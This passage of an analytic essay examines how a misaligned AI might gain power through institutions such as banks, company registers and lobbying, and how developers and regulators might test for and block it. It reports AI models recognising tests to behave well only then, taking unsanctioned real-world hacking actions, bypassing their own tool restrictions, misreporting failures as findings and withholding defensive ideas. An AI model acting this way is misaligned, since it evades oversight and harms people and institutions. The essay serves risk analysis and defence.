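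The four categories in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report are two kinds of chemical and biological weapons risk, automated research, and sabotage. Persuasion has no separate category, but sabotage includes a model manipulating the decisions of the organisation it works in.

| Organisation | Where persuasion or manipulation belongs | Whose aims it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Outside the framework, in rules for models and customers | The user's |
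| EU code, July 2025 | One of four risks that signatories must assess | Mostly the user's; loss of control is a separate risk |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A threshold of its own | The user's |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Part of sabotage | The model's |

Anthropic's category best fits a misaligned AI that slants briefings inside a ministry. It is a poor fit for the agent in the opening example, which founded a company and paid people to influence a government from outside. That agent could fall outside both the manipulation and sabotage categories, because the rules on manipulation cover human users with bad aims and the rules on sabotage cover models that misuse their position inside an organisation.

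### What zero incidents can prove

Suppose that a developer audits a model in 300 independent trials and never sees it seek power. If the true rate of power-seeking is *p* per trial, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that the record leaves plausible, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, is the one at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

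The clean record is compatible with an incident rate of just under 1 per cent, which would mean almost 10,000 incidents if the model then handled a million similar tasks. For *n* trials without an incident, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the rate is about 3/*n*.

| Trials with no incident | Highest plausible rate | Incidents in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
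| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

These are upper limits, so the true number of incidents could be zero, and most incidents would probably be minor. Still, 300 trials would have about a 74 per cent chance of missing a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 tasks. An AI that slanted only a few important briefings could have a rate well below one in 1,000.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 trials are 30 repeats of each of ten scenarios, and the scenario largely determines what the model does, the developer effectively has closer to ten trials. The highest plausible rate is then about 26 per cent. Adding new kinds of scenario would help much more than rewording the same ten.

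The evidence is weaker still if the model can recognise tests. If it recognises nine in ten and always behaves well in those, only about 30 of the 300 trials show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. The upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour in such cases then rises from 1 per cent to about 10 per cent. If the model recognises every test, a clean record is no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, however many trials there are.

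Anthropic's search for hacking incidents shows that even counting them can be hard. Anthropic first scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking exercises in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three break-ins. That search missed a set of exercises that also had internet access, and their transcripts contained a fourth break-in. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

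Three incidents in 141,000 is about one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. Neither figure is the chance that a model with internet access will attack a real system during a hacking exercise. Many transcripts in the larger collection had nothing to do with hacking. All four incidents also came from exercises built by the same outside partner, so they were hardly independent.

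A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) produced a much higher rate. Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a hacking exercise (21 per cent), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 35 per cent. Even 11 per cent is thousands of times higher than one in 47,000, so a rate from one setting can be a very poor guide to the rate in another.

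### Why testing is still worthwhile

To take power through institutions, an AI would have to earn money, manage people, write convincingly and notice when a plan is failing. Researchers can test many of these skills separately. If a model tries hard at one of them and fails, a route that depends on that skill is less likely to work for now. Developers can also repeat the test on each new model to see how fast the skill improves.

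Epoch AI's tests of office work are a good example. In the first round, six models did 11 realistic tasks from Epoch's own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). People graded each result against a list of requirements that a human employee would have to meet (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65 per cent of the requirements on average.

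Epoch would have rejected or sent back all the work, so a score of 65 per cent does not mean that a model completed 65 per cent of the tasks. The unmet requirements were often the difficult ones. For instance, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22 per cent of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. An AI that made the same mistake in a political campaign might conclude that voters disliked its message when its emails had never arrived.

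No model passed Hong's November round either. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 82 per cent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

These failures support the earlier point that current models would struggle with work as open-ended as winning over a ministry. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks like coding. The 17-point gap between two models with similar benchmark results shows that models can score about the same on an index and still differ in ways that matter in real work.

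But an AI would not always need to meet Epoch's standard. It could hire a consultant to correct its work, and thousands of mediocre comments on a proposed rule may serve its purpose as well as good ones. The failures may also not last. Epoch dropped a chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. This kind of progress can look slow until a model's work is good enough to use without correction, and then people hand over the whole task.

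AI can grade these tests faster than people can, but its grades may be biased. In the November results, the models preferred their own output to better work by people, so an AI judge might rate an AI's memo as more convincing than a real minister would.

### Testing outside the sandbox

Researchers can escape some of these limits by letting models interact with the real world, but a model's unintended actions can then affect real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described four kinds of action that Claude should not have taken. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed restrictions on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic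 judged the real-world impact minimal, but it notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its hacking tests either. Both decisions are easy to defend, since the people who run the websites that models could reach never agreed to take part in an experiment.

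However, the suspension will make some problems harder to find. Researchers can build a copy of a government form, but a model may treat the copy differently from the real form. Customers' agents still use the live internet, so some behaviour that Anthropic might have seen first in its own evaluations may now appear first in customers' work, where Anthropic sees less.

Field trials with consent avoid part of this problem. Andon Market's staff knew they worked for an AI, and Andon Labs guaranteed their pay. A bank or a company register could agree to receive applications from an AI and tell only a few of its managers which ones were tests. But people who have agreed to a trial may be more alert than usual.

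Researchers can also test institutions without using an AI. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and sent about 7,400 emails to firms in more than 180 countries that set up companies for clients. Nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper identification, and 22 per cent asked for none. An AI could have sent the same emails. An experiment like this measures how well an institutional check works against anyone, so the result doesn't go out of date when a new model appears. But it uses up the time of firms that never agreed to take part, and it covers only the first step of a route to harm.

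Incident reports describe real events and are useful for revealing failures that nobody thought to test for. They are a poor measure of how common those failures are, because they include only what somebody noticed and chose to report. The EU code asks signatories to report serious incidents such as deaths, disrupted infrastructure and major security breaches. A minister who received a slanted but accurate briefing would probably not know there was anything to report.

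Usage studies, which analyse large numbers of ordinary conversations, do not depend on anyone complaining. *Who's in Charge?* (Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used automated tools to check 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs or take over their decisions. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases. The conversations were real, so the model had no test to recognise, and the sample was large enough to find rare behaviour.

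A study like this still can't show what users went on to decide at work, and outsiders can rarely run one without the developer's help. Users in this study also gave higher ratings to the conversations with more potential to disempower them, so a developer that waited for complaints would miss many of the worst cases.

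## Can these routes be listed?

Researchers can test only for dangers they have thought of, so they usually start from a list. Lists of how an AI could take power differ in how much detail they give:

- A *resource list* names things an AI could use, such as money, staff, companies, followers and official roles. Carlsmith's eleven mechanisms are mostly of this kind.
- A *route list* names kinds of harm route, such as paying for influence over a government or slanting the advice its officials read.
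- A *plan list* names concrete plans with particular people, places and dates. One entry might be to register a company in Delaware in March, hire a certain lobbyist in May and defeat a certain bill in October.

### From five resources to a million plans

A resource list can fit on one page, but a plan list can't. Suppose an AI wants money, a company, staff, a public following and a role advising officials. It could acquire these five resources in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 different orders. Suppose also that there are ten ways to get each one, such as ten countries where it could register the company. The number of plans is then

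120 × 10⁵ = 12 million

Many of these orders make no sense. If the money has to come first, and the company has to come before the staff, only 12 orders remain, which still gives 1.2 million plans. An analyst who spent an hour on each would need about 600 working years.

There are too many possible plans for defenders to write down and block one by one. That doesn't show that the danger is large, because the plans could all fail for the same reason, as millions of designs for a ladder to the Moon would.

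### What list-makers say about their lists

Route lists mostly come with modest claims about their coverage. Anthropic's October 2025 pilot report described its pathways as the "most salient" ones. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe the space of such risks was "deeply understood" and that it was not arguing its list was sufficient. It claimed only that its eight pathways, together with others that involve similar risk factors and have similar remedies, cover the vast majority of the relevant risk.

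Anthropic's pathways end in intermediate outcomes, such as a model corrupting safety research, rather than in catastrophes. This makes a short list more plausible, because many catastrophes could begin with the same intermediate outcome.

But the claim depends on unlisted pathways having similar remedies to the listed ones. Anthropic can catch a model that tampers with Anthropic's code by monitoring how its staff use the model. That would not catch the agent in the opening example, which works for another firm. Anthropic's list could therefore include every pathway to sabotage and still leave out most of what the agent does.

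Other research is narrower but more detailed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses one type of route, in which AI agents inside AI companies start running without permission. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) argues that accounts of catastrophic risk rarely explain, step by step, how today's systems could come to pose that threat. Chin maps six risks from a hazard through an event to its consequences, including sudden and gradual loss of control.

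Each of Chin's maps follows one example scenario. The weapons map follows the release of a biological agent, one of several kinds of attack in that category. Chin says the maps are not meant to represent a whole risk quantitatively, and calls the categories in earlier overviews "fairly subjective". A map can show where someone could intervene in one scenario, but blocking that scenario may leave others open.

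### Are eight pathways enough?

Anthropic's August 2026 report goes further than the February one and argues that its threat modelling is sufficient. It divides the total expected harm from misalignment roughly as follows:

total = harm through listed pathways + harm through unlisted pathways + harm from deliberately engineered misalignment

Anthropic argues that the middle term is low because it thought carefully about how misalignment could cause a catastrophe, found these eight pathways, and has a strong case against each. But evidence about the listed pathways bears directly only on the first term, and it applies to the middle term only if the unlisted pathways are similar to the listed ones.

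Mowshowitz (thezvi) calls the list useful and necessary, but "not sufficient for the role it is assigned". He compares it to testing a model on examples that its developers used in training. A good score on those examples is weak evidence of how the model will do on new ones, which is why developers hold some back. Similarly, Anthropic's answers to the eight threats are strong evidence that it can handle others only if it did not prepare those answers with the eight in mind.

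He also points out that the pathways look "cartoonish" compared with the recent events at OpenAI that led to the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He says most of the harm in those events was incidental, including accidental corruption of the process that trains OpenAI's models. Anthropic can reply that it deliberately left honest mistakes out of its report. That is a fair defence, but it means a complete list of the pathways can still omit the kind of failure that happens next.

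METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) is more favourable. METR agreed, without significant objections, that low risk on all eight pathways in the February analysis would indicate low sabotage risk overall. It was less satisfied with the evidence on three pathways, including the one about governments, because that evidence relied on alignment tests that METR considered too insensitive. METR also recommended keeping some test methods in reserve so that developers could not tune a model to pass them. Mowshowitz applies the same idea to the list of pathways.

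There is a way to check whether a list is incomplete. Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a pond by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose that two teams separately list eight pathways each, and four appear on both lists. The estimated total is

8 × 8 / 4 = 16

Together, the teams have found 12 different pathways, so about four are probably still missing. The method assumes that the teams work independently and that every pathway is equally easy to think of. Researchers who have read the same papers will tend to think of the same pathways, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Identical lists would therefore be only weak evidence that no pathways are missing, though very different lists would still be good evidence that some are. METR assessed Anthropic's list rather than comparing it with one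 written independently, so its agreement is not this kind of test.

### Any one of many routes

Even if every takeover story is unlikely, the overall danger may not be small, because only one of the stories has to come true. Kaj Sotala made this *disjunctive* argument, which has the form "A or B or C", in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018). He was answering the common objection that each added detail makes a takeover story less likely, since all of its details have to come true.

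For example, Sotala points out that developers might release an AI, rather than it escaping as in the usual story. They might do so for profit, for criminal or ethical reasons, because they trusted it, or because they were desperate. An AI might also stay confined in name only. A company's AI might officially just give advice, but if the advice had never been wrong, nobody would want to risk their job by ignoring it. And a few crucial abilities might be enough, even if the AI weren't better than people at everything.

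Sotala classifies scenarios by how much power the AI gains, how capable it must be before it turns on people, where its abilities come from, how it becomes free to act, and how many AIs are involved. Multiplying the options Sotala mentions gives at least

2 × 2 × 3 × 7 × 2 = 168

types of route, though some combinations make little sense. Unlike a list of 1.2 million plans, someone could read this one in an afternoon.

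How much the disjunctive argument adds depends on whether the routes are really separate. Suppose that a route has five steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of success. It then succeeds about 3 per cent of the time. If an AI can try ten such routes, and failing at one does not affect the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.5⁵)¹⁰ ≈ 27%

Now suppose that all ten routes end with the same final step, and that this step has only a 1 per cent chance of success. The chance falls to

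0.01 × (1 − (1 − 0.5⁴)¹⁰) ≈ 0.5%

If every route depended on the same final step, and that step had a 1 per cent chance of success, adding more routes could never raise the overall chance of a takeover above 1 per cent. Institutional routes seem to share such a step, because the AI must eventually stop people from taking its power back. Sotala's argument is therefore strong evidence that an AI could begin in many ways, but much weaker evidence that any of them would lead to a takeover.

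### Danger without a stated route

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) go further in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. They argue that deploying an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that seeks power would be an unacceptable risk even if nobody could name a specific way it would gain power. They define AGI as AI that can match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work.

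Ngo and colleagues accept that people should reason cautiously about things nobody has yet clearly observed. But they argue against waiting, because nobody can formally verify how a neural network will behave, new abilities can appear with little warning, and AI is improving quickly. Researchers who waited until they could describe the route exactly might first see it when an AI was already using it.

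People often defend this kind of claim with a comparison to chess, which has two limits. A beginner who plays a grandmaster can be confident of losing without being able to predict a single move. But skill helps only if the position can be won, and a grandmaster with only a king left can't checkmate anyone. We also know that grandmasters beat beginners because they have done it many times, whereas no AI has ever taken over a country.

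A danger with no stated path is also hard to check. If someone shows that one route would fail, a believer can answer that the AI would find another, so no evidence could count against the danger. A vague route can also hide an impossible step. For example, "The AI becomes influential and then controls the government" leaves out nearly all of the explanation of how the AI would turn influence into control.

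The claim by Ngo and colleagues is conditional, so these objections weaken it less than they first appear to. Researchers can still test whether a particular system seeks power and how capable it is. If it seeks power and is more capable than the people supervising it, it is reasonable to expect its developer to show that deployment is safe. Aviation regulators likewise expect a manufacturer to show that an aircraft is safe, without waiting for a critic to predict how it will crash. But the argument includes no estimate of how likely a takeover is, and a bank or a ministry can't learn from it what to guard.

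### Explaining why correction fails

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets a stricter standard. Each step in a pathway needs its own argument, since evidence for one step does not establish the rest. Anyone who describes a pathway must also explain why people would fail to intervene or recover. In the paper's sequence for permanent disempowerment, important authority passes to AI, people lose meaningful influence, and they then lose every realistic way to get it back.

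The story of the audit bill falls well short of this standard.

| Step | What happens in the story | What still needs explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Important authority passes to AI | An agent controls a company and a campaign budget | How it gains authority over anyone outside the company |
| People lose meaningful influence | One bill is defeated | Why the bill's supporters keep losing |
| People lose every realistic way to recover it | Nothing yet | Why managers, courts and the police cannot stop the agent |
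| The loss is permanent | Nothing yet | Why no later government or crisis reverses it |

Sienicki and Sienicki add that delegation alone is not disempowerment, because people may still be able to overrule the AI, replace it or change the rules. This distinction is also useful for testing gradual accounts, where it can be easy to confuse "AI makes most of the decisions" with "people can't take the decisions back".

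An explanation can meet the standard without being a concrete plan. For example, correction might fail because each firm waits for others to stop using an AI before it stops. This explanation names no firm, country or date, but it covers a huge number of plans, and researchers could check it by asking firms how many competitors would have to stop first, or by studying how firms left other dominant suppliers. A list of routes with explanations like this is much more informative than a list of resources or a single detailed story.

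Anyone who says that institutions would correct the problem should likewise be able to say which institution would notice it, what that institution could do, and whether it could act without the AI's help.

### Defending without a list of plans

If defenders can't list the plans, they could watch the resources instead. A bank can check who owns an account without knowing whether the money will pay for a lobbyist or a laboratory. Chin similarly recommends some measures for features that many risks share, such as checking customers' identities to counter deliberate misuse, as well as specific measures for each mapped scenario.

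Honest people use the same resources, which makes misuse hard to detect. Suppose that misaligned AI systems run ten of a country's million companies. A check catches nine of them, but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, or about 10,000 companies. Investigators would have to look at more than 1,100 companies for each AI-run company they found. A list of routes would help them choose where to start. For example, they might look first at companies that spend heavily on defeating a law that doesn't affect their business.

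Resource lists are therefore a reasonable basis for general precautions, but they aren't enough to tell an AI's company from an ordinary one. Defenders could also list what people need to correct a mistake, such as the authority to overrule an AI, a replacement for it, and courts and elections that work without it. That list is also short, and making it doesn't require guessing the AI's plan. For example, a country with staff trained to work without the AI would have some protection even against routes nobody had thought of, but it would have to pay them every year, even if no emergency ever happened.

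## Does chokepoint reasoning carry over to takeover?

Defenders can stop many weapons plots by guarding one step if the plots all need the same material. To see whether they could do the same against an AI that works through institutions, we can check whether each of its main resources is a chokepoint, meaning a step that nearly every route must pass and that defenders can see, refuse and stop in time.

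| Resource | Does nearly every route need it? | Can defenders see the attempt? | Can they refuse? | Is there time to act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Yes for an AI working from outside, but it has many possible sources | Banks see who pays whom, but not why | Yes, banks can refuse or freeze an account | Usually |
| Labour | Mostly, until robots can do the work | Each worker sees only part of the plan | Each worker can, but another may accept | Usually |
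| Persuasion | Yes, but through countless channels | Public campaigns are visible, private conversations are not | Only the listeners can, one at a time | Often, because opinions change slowly |
| Companies | No, though they help | Registers show names, but not who makes the decisions | Registrars and courts can | Yes, unless the assets have already moved |
| Political access | Yes, if the route runs through government | Lobbying partly, slanted advice hardly at all | Officials can | Before a decision, but less so once a ministry depends on the AI |

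Most of these resources come from people or institutions that can refuse to provide them. A bank can close an account, a painter can turn down a job, and an official can cancel a meeting. A campaign that takes years gives them many chances to refuse.

Dangerous transactions are much harder to spot in a takeover through institutions than in the making of a bioweapon. A DNA supplier can compare an order with a list of dangerous sequences, but nobody could write a list of dangerous payments, because the danger comes from the payer's aim, which no form records. A misaligned AI's payment to a lobbyist looks just like a trade association's.

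Whether a step is necessary depends on how we draw the graph of routes to takeover. "Get money" can be drawn as one step, but it covers thousands of banks, customers and investors, and the AI needs only a few of them to say yes. Like DNA suppliers, they form a chokepoint only if they all apply the same check. A mediocre rule that binds every bank may therefore protect people better than an excellent rule at one bank. Even that rule would not constrain an AI that already drafts a ministry's briefing notes, because it needs neither a bank account nor a company.

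The step closest to a chokepoint, which the table omits, is the AI stopping people from removing it. Nearly every route seems to end with this step, and it requires influence over whoever controls the police and the army. A government knows who those people are and can refuse to let one AI system advise or direct them all. But defenders who wait for this step are relying on their last chance, and by then people may already depend on the AI too much to act.

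### Identity checks at banks

Banks apply some of the strictest existing institutional checks. When a company opens an account at an American bank, the bank must generally identify anyone who owns at least a quarter of the company and one person who manages it. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026), the Treasury relaxed this rule in February 2026. A bank now has to check only when the customer opens its first account there, when the bank learns something that casts doubt on the information it has, or when its own risk procedures call for a check.

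The European Union is making its anti-money-laundering rules more uniform. From 10 July 2027, one regulation will apply directly in every member state, covering insurers, crypto-asset firms, lawyers, notaries and company service providers as well as banks (Nonnemann, *How the EU's new AML regulation will change personal data processing*). The new EU Anti-Money Laundering Authority's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026) set out what these businesses must find out about customers at three levels of risk. On 2 December, the Authority added guidelines on monitoring existing customers, including for changes of ownership (Abbott Pugh, *AMLA wants firms to notice when ownership changes*, 2026).

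When every bank follows the same rules, "open an account" is closer to being a single step. But lawmakers designed those rules to stop money laundering, so banks check who answers for an account and where its money comes from. A bank would have little reason to object to an AI that earned its money honestly and spent it on lawful lobbying.

### Registers of who owns companies

A bank or journalist can look up who is really behind a company in an ownership register, if there is one. The United States has largely abandoned its own. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required most companies to report their real owners, and reporting began in 2024. The Treasury stopped enforcing the law against domestic companies in March 2025. On 11 August 2026 its financial crimes office, FinCEN, made the exemption permanent and announced that it would delete what Americans had already reported.

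Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners. A federal appeals court upheld the law in December 2025, though Morrison Foerster notes that a request for Supreme Court review is pending. The exemption is therefore the Treasury's choice, not the result of a ruling against the law.

In Europe the dispute is about who may see the registers. A 2018 directive opened them to everyone, but in November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck that rule down because it let an unlimited number of people learn about owners' finances. At least eight countries then suspended public access, according to Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026). The organisation replies that registers don't disclose anyone's net worth. It adds that in 2018 its Czech branch used Slovakia's open register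 to show that the Czech prime minister was the sole beneficiary of a major agricultural company.

New EU rules admit people with a "legitimate interest", and presume that journalists, campaigners and academics who work on money laundering have one. Member states had until July 2026 to put the detailed rules into law. In September the European Commission sent formal notices to 18 of the 27 for failing to show that they had done so. Two months later Austria's new rules were in force, but Abbott Pugh (2026, *Two months on*) could find no new step in eleven of the others.

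A restricted register still helps an investigator who already suspects a company. It helps less when nobody suspects anything yet, because the people most likely to stumble on something odd are outsiders who couldn't state an interest in advance.

Britain has gone furthest in checking that the names are real. Since November 2025 nobody can form a company there until its directors have verified their identities, and the people who control it must do so within 14 days. The Insolvency Service announced the first prosecutions for failing to do so in September, in *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026). About 90 per cent of live companies had complied a year after the rules began, according to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026). But Britain has about five million live companies, so roughly half a million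 had not.

### A person who answers for each company or agent

Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, who warned that AI-run companies could escape accountability by copying themselves, want every company to name at least one person who has "real control" of it and answers for its conduct. Existing law only partly requires this. British companies need at least one human director, and all directors of a Delaware corporation must be human. But Arbel and colleagues point out that the document that creates a Delaware LLC need not name its owners.

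Registrars can check that a person exists much more easily than they can check that the person has "real control". To check control, they would have to find out who made the company's decisions, perhaps by asking the director to explain a few recent ones. According to Markovic, Hoel and Aguirre also admit that they haven't worked out how far one country could restrict companies formed in another.

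They also propose a national registry of AI agents, with an identifier like a number plate that links each agent to a human supervisor. The A-corp's digital certificate would serve a similar purpose, and a bank could also check whether the certificate covered a particular payment.

A registry of AI agents would help only if banks and company registrars could tell agents from people and refused to deal with unregistered ones. Police can see when a car has no number plate, but an unregistered agent's email looks like anyone else's. A registry would also let someone connect a refused loan application to a rejected company filing if both carried the same identifier.

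Lobbying disclosure makes lobbying visible but gives no one the power to refuse it. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, American lobbyists must register and file quarterly reports on which clients they worked for, on which issues, and for how much money. Someone who knowingly and corruptly breaks the law can go to prison for up to five years. But the clerks who receive these reports can't turn a client away because they dislike its aims, and in a democracy they shouldn't be able to. The reports help other people respond, especially when readers can find out who owns the client.

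### Counting sources and noticing failures

None of these checks stops everybody, so it matters how they perform against an AI that can keep trying. Suppose that a takeover needs three resources, such as money, a company and access to officials, and that defenders block 90 per cent of the attempts to get each one. If each resource has *k* independent sources and the AI tries them all, its chance of getting all three is

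(1 − 0.9^*k*)³

| Sources of each resource | Chance of getting all three |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 7% |
| 20 | 68% |

A check that stops nine attempts in ten works very well if the AI has only one possible source for each thing it needs. If it has twenty sources for each, it succeeds about two times in three. There are far more than twenty banks, so this looks like a strong argument that institutional checks are hopeless.

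But the AI in this calculation can fail as often as it likes at no cost. Now suppose that sources are unlimited, but that defenders notice a share *n* of the attempts they block, and that one noticed failure ends the whole campaign. Let *x* be the chance that the AI gets a given resource before anyone notices. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1. With probability 0.9 × (1 − *n*) it fails unnoticed, and the AI is back where it started. So

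*x* = 0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − *n*) × *x*, which gives *x* = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9*n*)

and the chance of getting all three resources is *x*³.

| Share of blocked attempts noticed | Chance of getting all three |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1% | 77% |
| 5% | 33% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 50% | 0.6% |
| 100% | 0.1% |

If defenders notice half of the failed attempts, increasing the sources of each resource from five to unlimited raises the AI's chance of success only from 0.57 to 0.60 per cent. If they notice none, the same increase raises it from 7 to 100 per cent. Whether anyone learns from failed attempts can therefore matter more than the number of routes, which people often ask about when they argue about takeover.

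Stronger checks still help. From the 5 per cent row, halving the share of attempts that get through would lower the AI's chance from 33 to 13 per cent. Doubling the share of failures that defenders notice would instead lower it to 15 per cent. But if the AI has unlimited sources and its failures go unnoticed, blocking more attempts only delays its success.

### What the model assumes

In this model, noticing a failure means recognising it as part of an AI's campaign. This is hard because banks turn away many honest customers, and American financial institutions file more than four million reports of suspicious activity a year. A refused account, a declined job offer and a cancelled meeting also leave traces in three organisations that have no reason to share information. American law lets banks share suspicions about money laundering with each other, but a bank would seldom hear about the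 cancelled meeting. The real rate of noticing could well be closer to 5 per cent than to 50, though nobody has measured it.

The model also assumes that discovery ends the campaign everywhere. An AI with many copies could run separate campaigns, so that exposing one leaves the rest untouched. At the 50 per cent rate, a hundred such campaigns would have a

1 − (1 − 0.006)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 45%

chance that at least one gets all three resources. Defenders would need to respond to one discovery by looking for other campaigns by the same model, much as a hospital that finds one contaminated batch of a drug checks the others.

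Assuming that the AI never learns from a refusal makes it look weaker than it might be, because a capable AI would probably do better on its tenth application than on its first. Other assumptions make it look stronger: nobody ever catches it after a successful attempt, it never runs out of money while it keeps trying, and the sources are independent. If every bank used the same screening software, an application that failed at one would probably fail at the rest, so twenty banks would give the AI little more than one chance.

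Finally, to complete a takeover, the AI would have to get all three resources and then keep people from taking them back. These percentages cover only getting the resources, so they are upper limits on its chance of completing this kind of route.

### Whether defences could keep up

The model keeps the defenders' abilities fixed, but they would have AI too. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a similar point in *My response to AI 2027* (Vitalik, 2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its darker ending, a misaligned AI wins the trust of its developer and the US government, and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve.

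He goes through the AI's tools one at a time. Against a pathogen, cleaner air might cut transmission fourfold, instant testing threefold and a stronger immune response by half as much again. Together that is

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so cutting transmission eighteenfold would stop even measles from spreading. Developers could defend against hacking by running the best bug-finding AI on their own code before release. People could defend against persuasion with their own AI that warns them about manipulation, which could help even if it were somewhat weaker than the persuader. Buterin accepts that not everyone would get one in time, but thinks protecting the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions might be enough.

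None of this has to work perfectly. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so it might not attack if there were a good chance of partly failing.

Buterin's defences against weapons depend on three preconditions. The AI must not control all the local forces that provide physical security, it must not be able to hack every defence at once, and it must not dominate public debate so completely that nobody wants to build defences. An AI that took power through institutions would gain control of the police and public debate, so these defences work only if it has not already done so.

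In the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo agrees that a rival company with an aligned AI could prepare a defence against any particular attack (Kokotajlo, 2025). But he expects power to be too concentrated by then, because companies will have merged or gone out of business, and he fears that a rival six months behind would lose. If all the most capable AIs are misaligned, they would also be building the defences. Another commenter, abramdemski, adds that they could fail to produce whichever defence would stop them, or produce a poor version.

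Tom Davidson doubts that a misaligned AI could withhold good ideas for defensive projects without giving itself away. The company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising projects, have human experts write their own list, and look for good ideas that the AI had left out. Kokotajlo replies that people would not agree on what an omission meant. He argues that outsiders could list reforms that would stop OpenAI's leaders from gaining too much power, but few people treat the absence of those reforms as proof of bad intentions.

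A small example shows why both have a point. Suppose the experts think of half of all useful projects, and the AI deliberately leaves out three that would stop it. The experts will list at least one of the three with probability 1 − 0.5³, or about 88 per cent. But if the AI has also innocently missed ten other projects, the experts will list about five of those as well, and they won't be able to tell which omissions were deliberate. The comparison would probably work in a company that already distrusted its AI. Kokotajlo concedes this when another commenter presses him, but he expects the company's leaders to trust it.

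The disagreement is mostly about how many independent AI developers there will be. For now, several companies sell models of similar ability. Abramdemski warns that even hundreds of developers might not be enough if they all train on similar data with similar methods. But Davidson points out that any takeover that needs new physical infrastructure would take years, so a six-month lag between developers may not be decisive. This applies even more to institutional routes, because a two-year lobbying campaign would leave a slightly weaker AI plenty of time to help people understand the campaign.

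Buterin and Kokotajlo also disagree about which defences to build. Buterin prefers to "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves", meaning he would make targets harder to attack instead of trying to stop every attacker. This is partly because a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system and use it to attack. Most of the institutional checks described above try to stop attackers, and an agent registry maintained by an AI would be a good example of what Buterin fears. Training staff to work without AI, or giving an official a second model to check a briefing, is closer to protecting the target. Kokotajlo replies that we deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour isn't feasible. He would decide case by case, which seems right for institutions too, since a bank can't protect itself against a customer whose identity it doesn't know.

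### Guarding the source

Defenders could also guard what the AI itself needs. Every route in the table requires a capable AI that is running somewhere and has permission to act.

Computing power is a good chokepoint for building the most capable models. Training one takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, only a few companies can make the best chips, and the data centres are hard to hide and take months or years to build. Buterin thinks a treaty on the most advanced hardware is probably the least intrusive reliable way to slow risky AI development, but worries that armed forces would demand an exemption. Controls on chips can limit how many very capable models exist and give people more time, but an inspector counting chips can't tell whether a model is aligned. The controls are also much less effective against a model that already exists, because running one copy takes far fewer chips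 than training it did.

A model's weights are a chokepoint as long as they stay on the developer's servers. Everything the model does then passes through computers the developer controls, so the developer can watch for trouble and stop the model. This ends if somebody steals the weights or the developer publishes them.

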